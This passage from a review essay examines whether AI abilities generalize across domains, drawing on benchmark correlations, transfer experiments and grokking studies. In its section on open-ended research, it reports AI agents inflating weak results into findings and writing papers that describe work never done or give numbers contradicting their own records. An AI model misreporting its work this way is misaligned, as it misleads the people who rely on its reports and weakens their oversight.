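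One way around this problem is to study a later stage of training. Developers often take a model already trained on text about many subjects and train it further on one, such as mathematics. If this later stage includes no programming, researchers can treat programming as a new domain and measure whether it improves too. But the model has already seen a great deal of code, so any improvement may come from something general it learned from the mathematics or from better use of what it already knew.

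Another test is to ask a model for something nobody has written down, such as the answer to an open research question. The field is familiar and the training data covers most of the parts of the answer, but not the answer itself. This is closer to what Soares describes, since he was talking about an AI's most skilled feats, not whether it had read any biology. But a model can fail this test because the question is hard, even if its abilities generalize well.

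The same system can count as generalizing to new domains under one of these readings but not under another, so anyone who claims that an AI generalizes this way needs to specify what the domains are new to. Grokking raises the same problem, because whether a model has generalized depends on the evaluation distribution.

### Do abilities rise together?

If Claim 1a is true, a system that gets better in one domain should get better in others at the same time. The simplest test is whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest.

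Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, with 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require many steps with tools, and the others cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Among the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single component, the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, that figure would rarely exceed about 15% in a sample of this size. A model's average score on the other eleven benchmarks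 also predicted 77% of the variation on a professional benchmark that Zhu had held out.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores come from the same leaderboard operator, though, so the two results are not fully independent.

Much of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. That factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share, and removing the effect of date lowered its share to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero. The date effect is part of the finding for Claim 1a, because it means that scores in different domains have risen over the same years.

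The correlations are much weaker evidence that progress in one domain causes progress in another. If a company trains its next model on expert-written problems in mathematics, law and programming, all three scores would rise together even if nothing transferred between them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models also learn from largely the same text, and that developers know the benchmarks and try to do well on them. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, add that existing benchmarks heavily favor abilities that AI has already mastered and mostly leave out others, such as learning over a lifetime. Byrnes considers lifetime learning the decisive ability, so its omission matters here.

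The pattern may not be permanent either. Krakauer compared scores on four benchmarks across successive periods of AI development and found that one component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. These models improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. The last period contains only four models, so the decline could easily be due to which models happened to have complete scores.

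The time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, is easier to compare across domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines it as the time a human professional needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On software and research tasks, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons in other domains have grown exponentially at similar rates, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So a model that can complete tasks that take a professional a day in one field may manage only tasks that take minutes in another.

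### Does training in one domain help in another?

Controlled training experiments come closer to the causal question. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. To find out why, they took one base model, Qwen3-14B, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement: it wrote its own solutions, and training rewarded it when the final answer was correct. Another learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. These are the percentage scores:

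| Benchmark | Base model | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The two copies are almost equally good at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning got better, or at least no worse, at everything else. How far a skill extends to other domains therefore depends on how the model learned it, as well as on how skilled the model is. Some of the base scores are suspiciously low. The base model already follows most instructions, so it probably lost points on planning and conversation partly because its answers weren't in the expected form. The largest gains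 may therefore exaggerate how much reasoning ability transferred.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement on mathematics alone raised its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 58.5 to 82.9%. This gain may not be specific to training on mathematics, because another copy reached 82.3% after training only on ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a model of human preferences. That copy also rose from 71.6 to 79.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems, almost matching the 79.8% of the copy trained on mathematics.

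Such different kinds of training produce nearly the same gain, so the content of the training can't be what matters most. Both kinds probably brought out abilities that the model had already acquired in pretraining. Consistent with this, Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and programming. The improvement seems to be in reasoning, at least in mathematics, where the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% and formatting errors were already rare. But this is hard to describe as mastery of a new domain. It is closer to the case the four researchers described, in which prompts reveal a capability already present.

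Transfer can also run mainly in one direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares lower bounds on a model's accuracy in mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning. Training on mathematics raised the bound in every other domain, while training on the others left the bound for mathematics almost unchanged or slightly lower. If every domain taught the same lessons about thinking, as Soares's argument suggests, the choice of training domain shouldn't matter so much.

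### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Besides involving reasoning, all these domains have answers that a program can check. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the gains from mathematics carried over much less well to open-ended conversation. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges which reply is better, the score of the copy trained on mathematics rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, but the copy trained on chat reached 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers still reached only 30.3%.

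In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe the same divide in frontier AI, a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its main evidence from an experiment it calls a shadow evaluation. The team took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

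How the agents failed bears on Byrnes's idea of discernment. They had enough ideas, and the directions they proposed were much like those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and two papers is a very small sample, but a run with a different model and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

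Other tests in 2026 had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

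In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Success was easy to measure on this task, so the lack of a checkable answer can't fully explain the gap. Agents can still do well on long, messy projects. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one human intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable.

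Soares places the sharp left turn in the future, so none of these failures refutes him. But they make it unlikely that training on checkable tasks had already given these agents a method of reasoning that works equally well in every domain. An agent with such a method might still have failed to answer the research questions, but it would have been better at noticing that it hadn't answered them.

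## Experiments on how far suddenly learned solutions carry

The research agents had not recently gone through a sudden jump in ability, so their failures are only indirect evidence about how far a suddenly learned solution carries over to other tasks. A more direct test is to take a network that has grokked one task and give it another.

### Reusing parts of a grokked network

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic operations (modulo 97) until the networks grokked, then moved parts of each trained network into a new one. They froze these parts and trained the rest of the new network on a different operation. In some runs the frozen part was the embedding, and in others it was everything between the embedding and the output weights.

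A useful part should let the new network grok from a smaller share of the table. These are the smallest shares that worked, with "never" where no share did:

| New operation | From scratch | Frozen embedding from addition | Frozen middle from addition | Frozen middle from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 30% | 30% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | never | never |
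| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never | never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never | never |

The frozen parts helped with simple expressions such as 2a + b. With higher powers, they mostly made no difference or did harm. A network can learn (a + b)³ from scratch with 30% of the table, but no network learned it when its middle was taken from an addition network and frozen, even though the obvious way to compute (a + b)³ starts with adding a and b.

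Some of these failures may be due to the method. The frozen middle of a subtraction network didn't help with learning subtraction again, so a new embedding can't always adapt to a frozen middle, even when the operation stays the same.

Furuta and colleagues also trained single networks on several operations at once. Addition, subtraction and multiplication all grokked in the same network. Each operation alone had needed only 30% of its table, but training them together took more. A network trained on 30% of the table for a² + ab + b² alone failed to generalize, but adding a² + b² and (a + b)² to the training data helped it do so. Abilities can therefore rise together, as Claim 1a requires, but here all of them were in the training data.

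*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tested whether grokking addition helps with subtraction. The researchers froze networks trained on addition modulo 113 and trained only a linear readout to report the difference of the two numbers. The readouts worked better on networks that had grokked addition than on networks that had not.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used a network that had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 as the teacher for a second network, the student, learning arithmetic modulo 107. They trained the student to match both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. Given only 20% of the modulo 107 table, a network failed to grok within 30,000 training steps without the teacher but generalized quickly with it.

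Only the modulus changes, though the paper describes this as transfer to a different distribution. For addition, slightly more than half of the entries in the new table are the same under both moduli. When Singh and colleagues continued training the grokked network itself on the new modulus, it learned the new table quickly but soon lost the old one, unless they used distillation to preserve it.

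A new operation or modulus is on the fourth rung of the ladder of scope, which covers new functions of the same family. But a solution counts as reaching a rung only if the network needs no further training, and all of these networks needed it, so grokking gave them at most a head start on the new task.

### Learning a new rule from examples

A network that could learn a new operation without further training would match Claim 1 better. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) built one in *Learning to grok*. Their tasks have the form z = ax + by modulo 29, and each choice of a and b is a separate task, giving 841 tasks. The network reads up to 32 worked examples, each with values for x, y and z, and must find z for a new x and y without being told a or b. Learning from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

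The researchers trained networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the others. Six-layer networks trained on few tasks could answer new questions about those tasks but could not solve new tasks. They seem to have memorized a list of rules and used the examples to choose one. Networks trained on 256 tasks or more, about 30% of the total, could also solve new tasks.

Four-layer networks did this by combining examples. Suppose the examples show that the pair (1, 2) gives 18 and (3, 1) gives 24. The pair (4, 3) is the sum of those pairs, so its answer is 18 + 24 = 42, which is 13 modulo 29. This works for any a and b, so the network doesn't need to have seen the task before. Two-layer networks mostly used a weaker method that rescales a single example. Since (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), its answer is twice 18, or 7 modulo 29. This method fails whenever the new pair isn't a multiple of one in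 the examples.

This is a success on the fourth rung. But the main transition appears when comparing separate networks trained on different numbers of tasks, whereas in the standard grokking experiment a single network improves late in training.

In six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training went on. He, Doshi and colleagues think that memorizing circuits had less influence than generalizing ones at first but eventually had more. The result also depended on including every training task equally often in each batch. With ordinary random batches, the networks couldn't learn any of the tasks.

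*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) followed this up with networks trained on 32 to 512 tasks. The networks answered new questions about new tasks only at the highest task counts, and only if the researchers chose the share of training data carefully.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar transition with ordinary linear functions of ten variables. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained networks on functions whose directions lay within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on all directions, including nearly opposite ones. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on directions like those in training. Above that, the networks did about equally well on all directions,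 even though at 120 degrees the most distant test functions were at least 55 degrees from any training function.

This is a smaller generalization than it sounds. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, so the training data already covered most of the family. With noisy data, the transition came at around 135 degrees, a range that includes more than 99% of directions.

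### Two-step questions

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used facts instead of arithmetic. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and linked each entity to others through 20 of the relations, which makes 40,000 facts. Realistic examples would be that Marie's husband is Pierre and that Pierre was born in Paris. The network also trained on two-step questions, such as where Marie's husband was born. It had to answer directly, without writing down the intermediate entity, Pierre.

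The researchers trained the network on 2,000 of the facts individually but kept them out of all the two-step training questions. They tested it separately on new two-step questions about the other facts and on two-step questions about the reserved ones.

An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then it had never scored above 9.2% on new questions about ordinary facts, but its accuracy on them came close to 100% after roughly fifty times as many steps. Its accuracy on the reserved facts stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

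The second test is barely above the first rung, because the network had trained on every symbol and fact in it and the rule for combining them was the same. The only difference was that these facts had never appeared in a two-step question.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the way the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up the first fact, and its upper layers look up the second. These layers have separate weights, so the upper layers need their own copies of the facts. Training stores a copy there only if the fact has appeared as the second step of a question.

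The researchers also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. These networks grokked too, and they succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. They look up both facts in parallel in the same lower layers, so they need only one copy of each. How far the grokked solution generalized therefore depended on the circuit's layout, which the researchers couldn't have inferred from the accuracy curve for ordinary facts.

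In a harder version of the comparison task, the researchers left out some entities' attributes, such as their ages, so the network could infer them only from comparisons with other entities. The network with such a circuit scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading language models at the time, received the facts as text and scored between 11% and 37%, where guessing would give 33%. But the small network had trained at length on this one set of facts, so its score is evidence of strong reasoning about those facts rather than ability across many domains.

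Wang and colleagues suggested reusing the same layers for both steps, so that one copy of each fact would be enough. Later experiments mostly support this. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) used the same design of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, and ran the data through the same four layers several times. Networks trained this way could combine facts that had never appeared in a two-step question.

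The improvement is only partial, though. *DiscoLoop* (2026) used two separate sets of 5,000 facts and took the two-step training questions from only one of them. A looped network answered some questions about the other set, but its accuracy was far from perfect. The looped network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also fell short of perfect accuracy, and the paper notes that earlier work reached nearly 100% by training models to write out the intermediate entity. Researchers got models to use the reserved facts in two-step questions by changing the architecture or having the model reason in writing, while no amount of extra training worked in the standard architecture.

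### New facts after grokking

If a network has learned the general rule for two-step questions, it should be able to apply it to any fact it learns afterwards. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with a transformer that shares weights between its layers. It used the same kind of data as Wang and colleagues, with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, 2,000 of which were reserved. The transformer was trained on about 684,000 two-step questions, 18 for every fact that was not reserved.

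The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct intermediate entity began to appear consistently in its middle layers on two-step questions about the reserved facts. The researchers saw this by matching the values in each layer to the entity they most resembled. The network's final answers became reliable only after a million steps.

They then added 2,000 new facts, which linked familiar entities through relations those entities hadn't had before. They trained the network further on these, 8,000 old facts, and the two-step questions that could be answered using only those old facts.

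The network could use new facts in the first step but not in the second. If it learns that Marie's neighbour is Paul, and Paul's birthplace is an old fact, it can often answer where Marie's neighbour was born without practice on questions of that kind. But when Paul's birthplace is the new fact, the network still correctly identifies Paul in its middle layers and then fails to retrieve his birthplace.

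A plausible explanation is that the network's first step looks up a fact about an entity named in the question, while the second has to start from the network's own internal representation of Paul. Training on the new fact alone may not connect it to that representation. To use new facts in the second step, the network needed either another grokking phase or much more training data with the new facts in two-step questions.

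The longer training needed for grokking gave no advantage here. The researchers trained another network with extra questions that used each reserved fact in both positions. It answered correctly within 300,000 steps, using the same internal route as the grokked network, and handled new facts just as well. They cite this as part of the evidence that grokking adds facts to an existing reasoning path.

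They also found what they call fake grokking. In one run, they added questions that used the reserved facts only in the second position. Accuracy on unseen questions still rose late, as it does in grokking, but the intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers when the network answered correctly. This network later memorized the new facts but couldn't use them in two-step questions at all. Two networks can therefore both appear to grok and do about equally well on the original test, but differ in what they can do with new information.

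He, Zhang and colleagues couldn't map when fake grokking occurs, because each run can take more than a million steps. Their results apply only to transformers that share weights between layers.

### A jump from 0 to 100%

All these networks were small and started from random weights. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already trained language model with 4 billion weights. They built a set of programming problems called DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before, or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

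One group of problems is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for it, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. A program in this language can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and route the robot according to the colour it finds. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain pattern, such as blue, red, red, red, anywhere on it.

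Before training, the model solved none of these problems in 128 attempts. In one failed attempt, its program rejected the tape at the first wrong colour, so it missed any pattern that started further along. After training, its program for the same problem tracked how much of the pattern it had matched and started again after a mismatch.

The training method compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the model for the share of test cases its program passed. The model improved at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved 100% of the test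 problems.

Each step involved 768 attempts, so a success rate below 1% means fewer than eight successes per step. The learning signal during the long plateau was tiny but not zero.

A different model, with 14 billion weights, made a similar jump on the same family. But on a harder family called PREPEND, where the program has to put colours at the front of the tape, the 4-billion-weight model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

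### Two senses of "grokking"

Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, but the word originally referred to delayed success on held-out examples of a single task, as *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) points out.

In DELTA, the jump is in the training reward. The curves plot the success rate on training problems, which the model was failing before the jump and had not memorized any solutions to. In Amir's terms, there is no long gap between the memorization time and the grokking time, so this isn't delayed generalization.

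In grokking, one circuit replaces another, but in DELTA there was no memorizing circuit that already gave the right answers.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of jumps in this second sense. It considers reinforcement learning on a mix of short and long problems, where only the final answer earns a reward. At first, nearly all the rewards on long problems come from lucky guesses, which teach the model nothing useful. Meanwhile, training on short problems keeps improving the skills needed for long ones, even after scores on the short ones have stopped rising. Once the model works through long problems without mistakes often enough, its reward climbs quickly. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this plateau and jump occur when the long problems are much harder than the short ones.

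This shows how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a score that gives no credit for partial success. It doesn't directly explain the jump on HAS, where all the problems came from one family.

### Harder, recombined and different problems

Sun and colleagues measured transfer on another part of DELTA, called BouncingSim, so their transfer results don't describe the model that went from 0 to 100%. In BouncingSim, the model has to write a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The 4-billion-weight model could already solve some of the simplest problems. The researchers trained it for 300 steps on 6,000 problems at the lowest difficulty, from six families that included rotating containers, moving containers, gravity and multiple balls. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200, after a long plateau.

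They then tested the trained model on new problems:

| Test problems | What is new | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | The particular scene | 70–85% |
| One level harder | Faster balls, tighter or more complex containers | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | The same, to a greater degree | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | The same, to a greater degree | Below 10% |
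| Two families combined | For example, a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Perfectly periodic paths | The ball repeats the same path forever | Near 0% |

The combined problems belong on the third rung, recombined skills. The result on these problems is the most impressive of the set because the model solved almost none of them before training. Sun and colleagues think programming makes such combinations easy. The program needs one piece of code for the moving container and another for gravity, and the model can combine them without inventing a new strategy.

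The failure on periodic paths is odd, because a ball on such a path obeys the same laws of motion as any other, and a correct simulation should in principle handle it. The trained model may have been writing programs that work for typical scenes but not for every scene.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer between families of Manufactoria puzzles by using training on one family, instead of partial credit, to prepare a model for HAS. After some basic problems, one copy of the model trained on REGEX, a family where the program must check whether the whole tape fits a pattern. It then mastered HAS almost completely. Another copy trained on COMPR, where the program reads the colours as binary digits and checks whether the number is large enough. That copy never got beyond a low success rate on HAS. The researchers didn't test whether training on Manufactoria puzzles makes a model better at the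 bouncing-ball problems.

The two preparatory families were about equally difficult and used the same invented language. REGEX helped because, like HAS, it involves matching patterns. So even within one small language, and with further training on the target family, skill carried over only between problems built on a similar idea.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Several later papers examine when reinforcement learning teaches a model something transferable. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies agents that have to switch to a new action after their own attempts fail. The result depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training only strengthened the model's existing tendencies, while above it the model discovered the new action and used it across different rules. The paper compares these sudden, shared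 transitions to grokking and to the formation of induction heads, though the researchers did not examine the models' internals. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single dramatic training run like those in DELTA could easily mislead.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds a limit on how far basic skills transfer. In one test, training models to build binary search trees, which arrange items by a single number, didn't transfer strongly to building k-d trees, which arrange points by two coordinates in turn. Models trained on formal problems also improved only modestly on the same kinds of problem written in realistic prose. The researchers conclude that recombining known skills is easier than acquiring a new operation, which fits the results on BouncingSim.

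A model can also learn a good method but fail to use it on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models had to find several different solutions to problems built from artificial functions. After reinforcement learning, a model could reason effectively on problems like those in training but fall back on worse strategies when the functions were new and the problems harder. Another model, trained on a mixture designed to encourage the better strategy, did about equally well on familiar problems and much better on the new ones. As with fake grokking, performance on familiar problems didn't show which model had the more general method.

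*GlyphBench* (2026) comes closest to a test of transfer to new domains. The researchers trained one model on 100 game tasks with different rules. Within 100 steps, its average score on new instances of these tasks rose from 0.012 to 0.319. They then tested it on reasoning problems from outside the games and found evidence that training on games can transfer to these problems better than the same amount of training on mathematics or programming. However, the model had already seen problems of this kind in earlier training.

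### Do suddenness and breadth occur together?

Suddenly learned skills can carry over to problems that combine them, on a modest scale. The best example is BouncingSim, where the combined problems require skills that the model mostly lacked until the jump near step 200. By step 300 it was solving more than half of these problems, so it must have become able to recombine the skills at the jump or soon after. The timing can't be narrowed further because Sun and colleagues measured transfer only before and after training.

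In these experiments, how widely a solution applies depends more on the variety of the training data than on how suddenly the network improves. The model that could combine bouncing-ball skills had trained on six families of problems. The networks that could infer new modular functions needed at least 256 training tasks, and those in the experiment by Goddard and colleagues needed to train on most of the directions in the space. By contrast, grokking a single operation gave networks only a head start on closely related ones, and a network that grokked two-step questions couldn't fully use the next fact it learned.

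None of the experiments shows a sudden gain that extends to a new domain. *GlyphBench* reports the broadest transfer, but as an average over 100 tasks, which could rise smoothly even if the model learned each game suddenly. To find out whether a jump on one task brings gains elsewhere, researchers would have to test the model on unrelated tasks at short intervals before, during and after the jump.

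## What is replaced inside a grokking network, and how abruptly

In grokking, accuracy on unseen inputs jumps, but the change inside the network can be much slower. Modular addition is the best task for checking this, because researchers know which method the network ends up using and can look for it earlier in training.

### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues found that their main network adds numbers using rotations at five key frequencies. They used this to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump in performance. Each measure is the loss after part of the network's output is removed.

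Restricted loss is the loss when only the part of the output that the Fourier algorithm produces at the five key frequencies is kept. If it is low, that part could solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should hardly affect memorized answers, because memorization is spread across all the frequencies, but it should disrupt answers that the network computes by rotation. A rising excluded loss therefore indicates that the training answers depend more and more on the generalizing circuit.

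The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Circuit formation lasts 8,000 epochs, during which the ordinary loss curves show no visible change. In this gradual circuit replacement, the network keeps answering the training pairs correctly but relies less on memory and more on rotations. The held-out loss stays high because the memorizing circuit is still strong, and its confident wrong answers on pairs it hasn't stored outweigh the right ones. The loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorizing circuit. The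 sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from the gradual amplification of a mechanism, "rather than being a sudden shift". An earlier, 2022 write-up of this research emphasized abruptness more. It also reported that the generalizing circuit develops smoothly, well before accuracy jumps, but it described grokking as a phase change. It suggested a feedback loop in which the parts of a circuit are useful only in combination, so training at first strengthens each part slowly. As one part improves, the others become more useful, and they all grow faster.

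These accounts are compatible, since growth can accelerate without jumping. One result in the 2023 paper suggests that cleanup isn't the only source of abruptness. With enough data, the network has no memorized solution to clear away, and its held-out loss falls at the same time as its training loss, but both still drop sharply some way into training.

Restricted loss is not perfectly smooth, because its slope changes when grokking begins. Researchers also have to know the final network's frequencies before they can calculate either measure, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. The jump is sudden only in a relative sense, since cleanup takes 4,600 epochs, about a third of the time from the start of training to the end of that phase.

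### Why training replaces a circuit that works

Training replaces the memorizing circuit even though that circuit already gets every training pair right. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because the generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it can produce the same scores with smaller weights.

The weight decay penalty is αP²/2, where P is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and α sets the penalty's strength. Even after the network gets every training answer right, it can lower the ordinary loss by scoring the right answers further above the others. But this usually takes larger weights, which increase the penalty.

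Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 to reach a certain level of confidence, and the generalizing circuit needs only 6. The penalties are then 50α and 18α. Relying more on the generalizing circuit lowers the penalty without reducing confidence, so training shifts toward it.

The generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one because it is more efficient, and it does so late because it is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training adjusted only how much each one contributed. Each contribution was the product of two numbers, and the growth of one number depended on the size of the other, so a circuit that started with small numbers grew slowly at first. The generalizing table's contribution began to grow substantially only around step 2,500, and then it displaced the memorizing table's. When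 the researchers made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned equally fast, the test loss fell along with the training loss, so there was no grokking.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, whereas a rule covers new examples without any extra storage. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient. They compared networks that could only memorize, because their training answers were random, with networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the networks using the Fourier algorithm did not. Individual networks varied a lot, and some memorizing networks were more efficient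 than some generalizing ones.

The theory also predicted that grokking could run backwards, which the researchers call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the full addition table and trained them further on a small part of it, adding no new examples. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

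Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and both might end up contributing to the output. Of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or improved in several steps, before generalizing fully. The replacement can therefore be slow or partial, even on the task that produced the famous curves of sudden generalization.

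Varma and colleagues say that the biggest limitation of their explanation is its reliance on weight decay, because networks can grok without it. They suspect that other aspects of training also favour efficient circuits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model that groks without weight decay. Even when the weight on the useful feature is nearly right, leftover weight on irrelevant features can keep test accuracy low. This resembles a network before cleanup, when a good solution exists but something else obscures it.

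*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes the competition in terms of speed. It predicts the model size at which grokking begins from the time a network takes to memorize and the time it takes to generalize. As the modulus grew, the range of sizes that consistently grokked became narrower. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs. Even on modular addition, then, whether the delay appears reliably depends on the model size and the modulus.

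### How a slow change produces a sudden jump

Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it changes only when the right answer's score overtakes the highest score among the wrong ones. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this can matter.

Suppose the generalizing signal rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 8,000 steps, and each held-out answer becomes correct when the signal passes its own threshold, somewhere between 7.9 and 8.1. The signal reaches 7.9 at step 6,320 and 8.1 at step 6,480, so accuracy goes from 0 to 100% in 160 steps, or 2% of the run, even though the signal grows at a constant rate. If the thresholds were spread between 2 and 9, the same rise in accuracy would take 5,600 steps.

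The jump is sharp because the thresholds are close together. This is plausible for modular addition because the Fourier algorithm works equally well for every pair, so held-out pairs should differ mainly in how much the memorizing circuit interferes. Varma and colleagues found that accuracy changes sharply with the ratio between the two circuits. A test that mixes easy and hard problems would probably show a slower rise.

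Amir goes further and constructs a model whose accuracy jumps although no circuit replaces another. The model has two weights, one that learns fast and one that learns slowly. The features, which are the functions of the input that these weights multiply, never change. The model has to say whether a number z is positive or negative, where z lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. Its answer is the sign of a score, which changes during training as follows:

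score = z(1 − 2e^(−st)) + ¼e^(−ft)

Here t is the training time, and s and f are the learning rates of the slow and fast weights. At the start the score is −z + ¼, which has the wrong sign for every z. The expression in brackets turns positive at t = (ln 2)/s, and all the answers flip from wrong to right around then. The last term has almost vanished by that time, so it makes some answers flip only slightly before others.

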